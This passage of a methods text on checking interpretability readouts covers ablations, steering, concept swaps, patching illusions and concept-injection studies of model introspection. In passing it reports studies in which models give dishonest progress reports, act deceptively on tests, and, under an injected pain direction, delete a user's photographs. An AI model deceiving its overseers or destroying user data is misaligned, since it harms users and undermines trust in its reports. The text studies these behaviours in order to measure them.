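| Any of 50 words, top 10, one layer and 10 tokens chosen beforehand | 0.05 |

Choosing the cells beforehand reduces the expected number from 40 to 0.05, more than any stricter rule about rank could here.

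Real readouts depart from this model partly because words are not equally likely. Nanda points out that a list of top scores favours tokens whose scores vary a lot, and suspects that this may partly explain why English words appear in the lens when the prompt is in Chinese. The subject of the text also matters. For example, "fake" should be common in readouts from an article about forged paintings, however the language model assesses the article itself.

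The cells are also not independent. In the middle layers, the same word tends to stay in first place over nearby tokens, far more than it would if the positions were in random order. This bunches a word's appearances together without changing their expected number. If a word always fills a block of 20 cells when it appears, then 0.8 expected appearances amount to 0.04 expected blocks. The chance of seeing the word at all falls from 55% to about 4%, but when it does appear, it appears 20 times, and those appearances count as one piece of evidence. Related words also bunch together, as "whale", "fish" and "ocean" did when "shark" brought them up, so five words on one theme may also reflect a single association.

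For these reasons, researchers should estimate the chance rate from real text by applying the same word list and rule to passages of equal length that lack the property in question. If 12 of 100 such passages produce a hit, a hit in the passage of interest is weak evidence of the property. Gong and colleagues use a less demanding random baseline, which shuffles the whole ranking separately at each layer and so makes every word equally likely again.

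Researchers need to choose the word list before they look at the readout. In one experiment on Claude, the team picked words about fakery from those that had already appeared in the lens. This made sense there because the aim was to remove them from the activations, but words chosen that way will always turn up in the readouts they came from. Scoring a second list of unrelated words that are about as common in readouts of neutral text also helps. If both lists score equally well, the theme of the first doesn't matter.

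### Exchanged activations and blind readers

With a verbalizer, the most direct check is to keep the question and change the activation. Suppose an oracle answers "Spanish" when a researcher inserts activations from a Spanish passage and asks which language the text is in. If the researcher inserts activations from an English recipe instead, the answer should change to "English". If the oracle still answers "Spanish" in 30% of trials, then 30% is the baseline, because the question or the oracle's biases can produce that answer that often without the Spanish activations. Shuffling the numbers within an activation is a weaker test. It creates an input unlike any in the oracle's training, and a nonsensical answer to such an input reveals little about its answers to normal ones. Activations from real but unrelated passages don't have this problem.

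For a subtler property, the replacement passage should differ from the original only in that property. If the question is whether a model has detected a contradiction, the replacement should be the same puzzle without the contradiction. If the subject changed too, the verbalizer's answer could change because of the subject rather than the contradiction.

The earlier point about agreement between measures also applies to these tools. All three lenses use W_U, and near the end of the network they all converge on the next token, so their agreement there is almost automatic. A lens and a natural language autoencoder differ more, but Nanda notes that both depend on the structure of the model's embedding space (the way it represents tokens as lists of numbers). Agreement between them therefore supports each reading only somewhat.

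Most readers who suspect a theme can find it in 80,000 words of output. Blind scoring guards against this. The researcher collects readouts from, say, 20 passages with the property and 20 matched passages without it, then hides the labels and shuffles the readouts. A reader who has not seen the passages sorts the readouts into "with" and "without" groups, which can be any size. A reader guessing at random has about a 0.8% chance of getting at least 28 of the 40 right. A language model can do the sorting if it too sees only the readouts.

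Verbalizers also need a text-only baseline, because their descriptions often quote or paraphrase the passage, and a blind reader may recognise the property from that text. A second reader who sees only the passages can provide this baseline.

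## Intervening to see whether the state is used

A readout can correctly identify a concept that the model does not use. Text baselines, random labels and blind readers cannot reveal this, because they leave the model's computation unchanged. To find out whether later computation depends on the concept, a researcher has to change the activation and check whether the output changes.

### How a concept can be decodable and idle

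Suppose a later component multiplies the activation h by its weights W, and someone adds an amount α of a direction v to h. The component then computes

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

If a component reads an activation through weights W, and Wv is zero, adding v to the activation does not affect the component. A probe has its own weights, so it can still read v. Such directions must exist inside the MLP, the part of each layer that transforms what is already at a position, because its hidden activations have more dimensions than the residual stream it writes to. In the residual stream, many components read the same activation, so a direction is more likely to have a weak effect than none.

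A model can carry unused information for ordinary reasons. The information may have been needed only in earlier layers, or it may be relevant only to a question that is never asked.

### Removing a concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
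2. Delete every direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none does appreciably better than guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model predict words from the edited activations, and compare its accuracy with the original.

Deleting any direction may hurt a model, so the team also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. A second control checked whether the deletion had also removed correlated properties. The team gave the true labels back to the model, retrained its output layer, and measured whether accuracy recovered. If it didn't, the procedure had removed more than the intended property.

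BERT could see the word it had to predict, and was right 94% of the time before any deletion.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy without the property (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
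| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The start of a phrase was easy to decode, but BERT apparently did not use it. BERT did use part of speech, since deleting it lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while deleting random directions lowered it by about 4. Deleting grammatical relations caused the largest drop, but the evidence that BERT uses them is much weaker, because the procedure deleted 738 of the model's 768 dimensions, random deletion did almost as much damage, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 74%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance for the task.

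The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. When BERT predicted a hidden word, deleting information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The difference is small, but it suggests that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden.

Researchers can also remove many concepts at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* deleted the ten most active lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to output. This removes much of the J-space, the small part of an activation that a few lens directions can reproduce. Over the widest band of layers, the deletion reduced accuracy on two-step factual questions to near zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. This difference may only reflect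 that harder tasks are more fragile. However, on the same school mathematics problems, the deletion did less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which partly counts against that explanation.

An ablation can also use a second model as a control. The team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its conduct whenever someone interrupted it. Its average dishonesty score in uninterrupted progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is the worst. Deleting the lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but left the score of the model without this training at 0.25. On a second test, the deletion made both models more deceptive, raising the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the other's from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the effect there did not depend on the training.

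### Adding a concept

Steering adds a multiple of a concept's direction to the activation. The matched controls instead add a random direction of the same length or the direction of an unrelated concept, at the same layers and positions. The random direction shows how much an arbitrary disturbance of that size changes the output. The unrelated concept is a stricter control because the model responds more strongly to meaningful directions than to random ones.

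Researchers can also steer by subtracting a multiple of a direction. Nanda describes an example in Dehaene and colleagues, in which Nanda's team used the directions for Qwen tokens meaning "what does this mean". Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally pointed out the pun. When the team subtracted the directions, Qwen praised the nutritional value of eggs. The team used the largest multiple at which the model remained coherent, and scored only coherent replies that stayed on the subject. Steering at only one position did not work, and deleting the directions instead of subtracting a multiple of them had little effect.

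Nanda calls this decent evidence of a causal role but warns that steering may just be breaking the model. Steering can also work by making the model more or less likely to say a particular word. Once a model has written "pun", the rest of its reply will follow from that word, so it is safer to measure an answer that doesn't contain the concept's name. Even a specific effect shows only that the model can respond to the direction, not that it normally relies on it.

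### Swapping one concept for another

A swap removes one concept and adds another in the same step. Let V hold the lens directions for the source and target words, and let c be the pair of coordinates that says how much of each the activation contains. The edited activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two coordinates. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 and 5, and everything outside those two directions stays the same.

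The Claude team gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens but not in the prompt or the answer. When the team swapped it for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Damage from the swap is a poor explanation on its own, because it would be unlikely to produce the number of legs on an ant. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

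The direction for "spider" might overlap with the direction for "8", so the swap could change the answer without changing any reasoning. To check, the team also swapped the answers directly, at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it computes "8".

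This control gave a different result in Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are closely related, the model can reach the capital without a separate step through the country. The Qwen result is therefore weak evidence for an intermediate step, and the control is worth repeating for each model and set of questions.

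Another control swaps the part of the activation that the readout ignores. For 90 two-step prompts, the Claude team found a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over other prompts that implied the same concept, without using the lens. They split each direction into a J-space part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder.

| What the team swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
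|---|---|
| The J-space part | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

Holding the J-space fixed removed most of the remainder's effect, so later layers had apparently been copying the concept back into the J-space. Without this control, the middle figure would suggest that the model often uses the remainder directly.

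If a concept is available for general use, swapping it for another should change the answers to many questions. The team swapped "France" for "China" and asked for the capital, the language and the continent, and all three answers changed to match China. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked and none of the 48 between numbers did. Swaps tended to fail when the original word was weak in the lens, so the failures may reflect a poor match between the lens direction and the model's own representation.

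Exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's name for the passage's language, its example of an author who wrote in that language (Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez), and its word for hello in that language ("Bonjour" instead of "Hola"). The model could still write Spanish and notice a French sentence inserted into the passage.

The team made this swap only over the question's tokens, so a model continuing the passage can still attend to the Spanish words themselves, where the original activations were intact. In the line-length experiment, the team swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position. The stated length changed from 46 to 65, and the first letter of the number changed from F to S, but the line breaks stayed where they were. Swapping at every position addresses the problem of intact positions, but the lens showed no numbers while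 the model was continuing the text, so there was little to swap there.

### Patching from another prompt

Patching takes the replacement activation from a real run of the model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores a component's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and inserts the stored activation at the same place. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component carries information that matters for the location.

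The control for a patching experiment is a patch from a different source. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested whether three small models form a state that helps them name an object from its description. The study patched states from the description into a prompt that read only "this object" and measured how probable the object's name became. For comparison, it patched in states from descriptions of five unrelated objects and one closely related object, as well as random vectors of equal length. For one model, it also used states from a copy with random weights. The patches from unrelated objects show how much of the effect comes from inserting any description, and the patch from the related object shows whether the effect is specific to this name or shared by a whole category.

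The effect was clear when the patch covered all the description's tokens and weak when it covered a single position halfway through the network. The larger patch is close to inserting the description itself, so the model may compute the name afterwards. The result shows that the patched states contain the information needed to compute the name, but not that they already contained the name.

### Naming a concept and avoiding it

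The Jacobian lens selects directions that make a model say a word, so intervening on them might only change how readily the model says that word. The Claude team tested this with an experiment modelled on one from consciousness research, in which people have to avoid a response that a cue has just suggested. Avoiding it is a sign of conscious processing, since people can give the suggested response without being aware of the cue.

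Each item implied a concept without naming it. For example, the sentence about the trip with croissants, the Louvre and the iron tower implied France. In one condition, the model had to name the country the sentence described, and in the other, it had to name a different country. The team used 63 items on which the model did both reliably, with at most a 0.15 probability of saying the concept when told to avoid it.

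They then deleted the lens direction for the implied concept, either in the early part of the workspace (38% to 54% of the way through the network) or in the late part (75% to 92%).

| Where the team deleted "France" | Asked to name the country | Asked to name a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Early workspace layers | Says "France" almost as often as before | Says "France" about five times as often |
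| Late workspace layers | Says "France" less often | Says "France" less often |

If the direction represented only an intention to say "France", deleting it should make the word less likely under both instructions. Deleting it in the late layers had this effect, but deleting it in the early layers made the model more likely to say "France", which a simple readiness to say the word would not predict. Later computation seems to use the early representation to identify which country to avoid. Without it, the model still has the clues that suggest France but lacks something it needs to withhold the answer.

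The team kept only items with few failures, so almost any disturbance could increase failures, and the result could be an artifact of this selection. To test this, they made an equally large change along the direction of another concept from the same category. Failures rose slightly, but significantly less than when they deleted the implied concept. The fivefold increase starts from a low rate, so it gives little idea of how often the model failed.

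The deletion left the layers between 54% and 75% untouched, and the model could have worked out "France" again there from other information. So the experiment shows that naming does not require this direction in the early layers, but naming may still require an early representation of France in some other form.

Another test adapted from consciousness research concerns memory over a gap. People and other animals can learn that a signal predicts an event without being aware of the connection if the two overlap in time, but learning appears to require awareness when a second or two separates them. Dehaene and Naccache proposed an equivalent test for Claude, and their commentary in Dehaene and colleagues describes a version that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised. The first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying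 number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, deleting the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word over longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

The commentary gives no figures. Longer gaps may also make the task more sensitive to any damage, so the result needs a comparison with random deletions of equal size at each gap length.

### When the patch creates the effect

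Researchers often search for the direction whose patch changes the output most. Makelov and colleagues show that this search can find an effect the model never produces by itself. Patching prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length one gives

h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

where p_A and p_B measure how much of v each activation contains. Now let v = (u + w)/√2, where u and w are perpendicular directions of length one. Direction u differs between the prompts, but nothing later reads it. Direction w can change the output but has the same value in both prompts, so it is dormant. If A contains Δ more of u than B does, then p_A − p_B = Δ/√2, and the patch adds

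(Δ/2)u + (Δ/2)w

The u term has no effect. The w term moves the dormant direction to a value that neither prompt produced, and the output changes as if the patch had transferred a concept.

The team found such a case in a task where the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the 46.7% drop in the model's preference for the right name after patching one direction in an MLP layer with the 8% change after patching the entire layer. That contrast is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the effect is an artifact, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated by other means also had a larger effect than the corresponding whole patch. The better check is to remove the part of v that nothing downstream reads and patch along the rest. In the example, only w would remain, and since it is equal in both prompts,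 the effect would disappear.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. The layer might contain two real signals for the concept that normally cancel out, and patching along one would expose it. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible, because their analysis predicts that a direction will appear to work in every MLP layer between two components that exchange a feature. They also argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. The lens swaps have a further advantage because nobody fitted the direction for "spider" to the question about legs.

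### Backups and breakdowns

Redundancy can produce the opposite error, where an intervention has no effect on a model that was using the state. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with a small formula. A component normally passes on a value u, so x = u, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

The backup f adds nothing to the output y when x = u, and adds u when x has any other value. Setting x to zero therefore gives y = 0 + u, the same output as before, even though the component had been supplying all of that output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient to produce the output, as the main difficulty for causal methods.

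Researchers can guard against this by holding the backup at its normal value of zero while removing x. The output then falls to zero, showing the component's contribution. Removing both pathways together has the same effect, but the researcher has to know where the backup is. In a real network, it also helps to train a new probe on the edited activations to check that the concept is gone. Nanda expects deletions along lens directions to remove only a fraction of a concept, because the directions are approximate.

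A large effect can also come from pushing the activation into a state the model never encounters. To guard against this, researchers can apply random changes of equal size for comparison, check that the model still predicts unrelated text normally, and increase the strength of the edit gradually to see whether the specific effect appears before general damage does. Checking the size of the edit is not enough. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a patch along one direction can activate a dormant pathway even though the patch is never longer than the natural difference between the two activations.

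### Mappings that fit any network

More ambitious studies claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher chooses which part of the activation stands for each variable in the algorithm, swaps that part between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of swaps for which it does.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can match any network, even one with random weights, to any algorithm. A flexible map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as a flexible probe can memorise labels. Most studies use linear maps, which are harder to abuse, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in a non-linear map.

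A researcher should therefore fix the type of map in advance, fit it on one set of inputs and test it on another, and repeat the procedure on networks with random weights. Rival algorithms should be tested in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a high score for one explanation does not prevent an incompatible one from scoring equally well. If two algorithms score equally well, the researcher should find an intervention for which they predict different outputs.

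### What a null result means

If an intervention changes nothing, the model may not use the concept for that task. The intervention may also have missed part of the concept or acted at the wrong layers, or a backup mechanism may have taken over. The swaps between number words, for example, may have failed because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because the lens directions for those words don't match how the model represents them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

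A null result is informative when the same intervention works on another task. The swap from "Spanish" to "French" reliably changed the answers about the language, so an ineffective swap cannot explain why the continuation stayed the same. The number of trials still limits the conclusion. If an intervention has no effect on any of eight passages, its true success rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence, because an intervention with that rate would fail eight times in a row about 5% of the time. With no successes in 60 passages, the limit would fall to about 5%.

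## Using the model's own report as a second measurement

Once a reading has passed the earlier checks, an investigator can also ask the model about it. Suppose a probe for suspicion is high while a model reads a message, and the model later says it suspected a test. The two results confirm each other only if the model's answer depends on the state the probe detected. The model could give the same answer by rereading the message and saying what a suspicious reader would say.

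### Agreement that comes from the text

Suppose that half of a set of messages are sad and half are neutral. A probe and the model's own report each classify a message correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The share of messages on which they agree is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The probe and the report agree on 82% of messages, while two measures that each answered "sad" at random half the time would agree on 50%. All of the extra agreement comes from the difference between sad and neutral text. On the sad messages alone, the probe and the report each answer "sad" 90% of the time, and two unrelated measures with those rates would also agree 82% of the time.

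The contrastive method from consciousness research can't be used here, because the same text always produces the same activations. A researcher has to either make the text uninformative or change the activations while leaving the text alone. In the earlier experiment, Singh and colleagues predicted activation-based labels from the input embeddings, which shows how hard it is to make text uninformative.

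In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models to reason about their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The models appeared to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet this one.

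### Concept injection

Jack Lindsey's method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* changes the activations and keeps the text the same:

1. Take the direction for a word such as "bread", computed as in the experiments that told models to think about a word.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Add the direction at one layer from just before this question until the end of the answer.
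4. Repeat the prompt with nothing added.

The researcher knows what they put into the model, so they can check whether its report is correct. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. The state must also influence the report internally, rather than through text the model has already written. For example, a model that has mentioned the ocean in three consecutive sentences could infer from reading them that it is fixated on the ocean, and a report based on that inference would not meet this requirement.

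The last requirement is a metacognitive representation, which means the model must register something about its own state and not merely turn that state into words. If an injection pushes a model towards the word "love", the model may write "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because that word now scores highest. Asking the model whether there is an injected thought makes this less likely, because a push towards "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes". Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found the metacognitive representation itself.

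A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported a thought before naming the concept, and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the 2025 models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials. That figure is probably a little high because it comes from the best layer and injection strength in a search. None of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%.

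Some of the failures would be easy to miscount. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another trial, it reported the thought only after it had written "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence.

### A push towards "yes"

The disturbance from an injection may simply make a model say "yes" more often. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same directions while asking unrelated questions to which Opus 4.1 normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also claim to detect a thought because this lets it mention the concept. To remove that reason, Lindsey told the model to talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

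Open models have done worse on such controls. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, cites work by Hahami and colleagues in which a general shift towards answering "yes" could explain yes-or-no detection in Llama 3.1 8B. *Introspection or entropy?* compares the shift towards "yes" on the introspection question with the shift on unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection.

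*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. It found little general bias towards "yes" on simple questions, but questions worded like the original one were a harder test. At many layers, Qwen reported an injection into another model as often as an injection into itself. At one setting where it reported injections into itself clearly more often, it still claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It also agreed in 16% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

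Lederman and Mahowald still think the models detect something, because at such settings the models reported injected thoughts more often than they made any of these false claims. But a control question about simple facts would have missed most of the bias, so the unrelated question needs to be worded like the real one and be just as strange.

Researchers can avoid the bias by injecting a concept into one of ten sentences and asking the model which one. A general push towards "yes" doesn't help the model answer, and guessing is right 10% of the time. But a correct answer may require only ordinary reading, particularly if the injection is at an early layer, because the rest of the network can then process the concept much as it would an odd word in the sentence. Hahami and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was sensitive to injections only in early layers.

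### Noticing an anomaly and guessing its content

Lederman and Mahowald counted detection and naming separately. At its best layer, Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent trials but named the right concept in only 12.9%. Qwen's detection rate reached 53.9%, but its rate of correct naming was at most 13.9% at any layer. Neither model gave a false positive, although Qwen had only 30 control trials, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as 9.5%.

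The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three quarters of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words.

The models may name the concept correctly only because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, so it no longer acted on the words of the answer. Qwen's rate of correct naming fell sharply, but its detection rate did not. In a separate experiment, they replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the name of the concept. At one layer this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24%, while detection rose by at most about 11 percentage points at any layer. So the models seem to detect that something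 is unusual and then find a name for it by other means.

This would also explain why *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes under Lindsey's strict definition, which requires the model to give the right name. The choice of layers may have contributed, since one of the paper's searches covered layers 70, 90 and 100, while Lederman and Mahowald found the most detections at layer 30 and the fewest at layer 70.

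An experiment on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model suggests that the model's reports partly reflect which concept was injected. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) describes injecting one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation and then asking the model about it. The answers carried 0.61 bits of information about which concept it was, and 1.05 bits with a more informative prompt. Answers that flagged an injection regardless of the concept would carry none, and perfect naming of nine equally likely concepts would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

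Lederman and Mahowald object that this doesn't separate recognising a concept from being more likely to say its name. It helps to stop the injection before asking the question, but attention can still carry the concept forward from the altered positions, as it would carry a word from the text. The model's report that something is odd can therefore support a readout that detects anomalies, but it adds much less to one that identifies a particular concept.

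### Tampering or a strange prompt

In Lindsey's main experiment, each trial was either normal or injected, so "someone changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They did not change the activations directly.

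When the only possible answers were injection or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected many real injections and rarely gave false alarms on normal trials. They also frequently labelled the obsession prompt as an injection. This was not quite a mistake, since the prompt did put them in an unusual state and neither answer described it. With a third option for manipulated text, Llama performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version.

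These results remove the reason to think that the open models detect tampering in particular. The models may still be able to monitor their states, because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system could represent what is in a state without representing where it came from. Conversely, a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain size could pass the test without monitoring anything in the sense Singh and colleagues require.

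Two of Lindsey's results bear on this objection. When Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of a sentence, the Claude models could often both name the concept and copy the sentence correctly, so they were not simply confusing the injection with text. Lindsey also placed the word "bread" in Opus 4.1's reply where it did not belong. The model called the word an accident, but accepted it as intentional if Lindsey had injected the bread direction before that point. Its answer therefore depended on earlier activations as well as the words. However, a simple check of whether the word fitted those activations could produce the same behaviour. Singh and colleagues could not run their own test on Claude because outsiders cannot edit its activations.

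### Models that deny by default

The wording of the prompt greatly affects detection. Kulveit's Qwen model detected 0.3% of injections when asked plainly and 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In a summary of the same project, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report that the model almost always answers "no" to the plain question, even though the injection moves its scores slightly towards "yes".

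The logit lens showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in trials where their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. On unrelated questions, injections lowered that ratio, so a general bias towards "yes" cannot explain the rise.

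According to Ferrara's summary, Macar and colleagues traced the detection of injections to a circuit in which some features respond to the injection and suppress others that produce a default "no". The circuit emerged when the model was trained to give preferred answers. Lindsey likewise found that base models did no better on injected trials than their false-positive rate would predict. A dedicated circuit makes random disturbance a less likely explanation for the reports, but it could still signal only that something is wrong.

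If the informative prompt had only encouraged Qwen to say "yes", false positives should have risen much more. A low detection rate may therefore reflect a tendency to deny having the state. Researchers should try several wordings before concluding that a model cannot report a state, and repeat the control trials for each one. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it said yes in 20% of trials with no injection and 42% with one. Only two of the 50 responses with an injection suggested awareness of the concept.

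In *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the apparent introspection had other explanations. Shiller also examined the relationship between accurate reports and models' tendency to deny having mental states. The results are "fairly messy", and Shiller concludes that factors other than introspection can explain much of what looks like it. Only the leading companies can run these tests on the most plausible candidates for real introspection, so Shiller thinks those companies have to show that their models are different.

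This conclusion assumes that we should not expect current training methods to produce introspection, and someone who does expect it could read the same results more favourably. For the narrower purpose of confirming a readout, Shiller is right that anyone who treats a model's report as a measurement first needs evidence that the report tracks the state in that model.

### Pain that changes behaviour but not the report

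Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other related states. In a November 2026 study, Ferrara added this direction to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked what had changed. The study also included versions of the Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that removed their trained denial of feelings.

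The controls are more thorough than in most work on self-reports:

| Control | What the researcher does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Sham injection | Runs the whole procedure with nothing added | The question alone produces the report |
| Matched random direction | Adds a meaningless direction that disturbs the output equally | The model notices any disturbance |
| Text only | Shows the model its own altered answer without the injection | The model infers the state from what it wrote |
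| Delayed question | Stops the injection before asking | The injection puts words into the report |
| Another person's text | Leaves the injection on while the model judges a neutral passage | The injection colours every judgement about emotion |

Ferrara rescaled each random direction until its average effect on the next-token probabilities was within 3% of the pain direction's effect. Matching only their lengths would not have been enough, because in Lindsey's experiments random directions had to be much larger than concept directions before Claude reported them at all, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

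With the delayed question, the smaller models' reports almost never gave more information than their altered text did. Ferrara compared 108 combinations of model version, emotion, wording and dose. In 106 of them, no trial had a report that was right with the injected state present but wrong from the text alone. The other two had one such trial each. Qwen 32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials.

The delay might have given the state time to fade, so Ferrara also kept the injection on during the question and answer. At about the dose in the original pain study, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of trials. At a higher dose, Qwen 7B with the adapter named pain 2.2 percentage points more often when asked about itself than when asked about another person's neutral passage (95% interval 0.8 to 3.9). This was the only significant excess for naming pain, and it is hard to interpret because at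 this dose the models often wrote self-critical prose instead of answering, whatever they were asked.

In one condition with the delayed question, Llama did report some unspecified change 6.7 percentage points more often than the text explained. With the injection left on, sadness and fear exceeded the neutral-passage control in 6 of 20 comparisons, by 2 to 30 points.

The pain state was also still present just before the report, when a probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the altered text alone. The direction also affected choices. When Qwen 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under pain and 16% to 29% under sadness. In another version of the task, the order in which the prompt described the buttons strongly affected the model's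 choices, so the direction may partly be pushing the model towards the first option, though order alone would not explain the gap between pain and sadness.

Perhaps "pain" was the wrong word for what the direction represents. When Llama completed sentences about how it felt, the direction produced words such as "guilty" and "stupid" but none for physical pain. A model might therefore fail to choose "pain" even if it could report the state. But this wouldn't explain why, at about the original dose, Llama reported no change 94% of the time and Qwen 32B without the adapter always did.

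Ferrara also trained small adapters to report the injected states, using transcripts with identical text in every condition. The adapters were correct on every held-out task, so the information was available where the model forms its answer. But they had learned only to label particular directions. When some states were left out of training, the Qwen adapter named those states correctly in at most 6% of trials, and it labeled sadness as "pain" every time.

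A missing report is therefore weak evidence that a state is missing. Suppose that a state is present half the time and that a model reports it correctly in 20% of those cases, Lindsey's best rate for injected concepts. If the model never reports it falsely, silence lowers the probability of the state only from 50% to 44%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

A positive report would be more informative, raising the probability to about 87% even if the model falsely reported the state in 3% of the cases where it is absent. These figures apply only if the rates from injections also hold for states that arise naturally, which nobody has established.

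Asking a model about its state can also disturb that state, as it does in people. Ferrara cites Martorell and Bianchi's finding that asking a model to rate its state shifts the state being rated. A researcher should therefore take the readout from before the question. To test whether the answer depends on a naturally occurring state, the researcher can remove that state from the activations and ask again. They can then compare the change in the answer with the change after removing a matched random direction.

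## A complete check of one reading: does the model represent that it is being tested?

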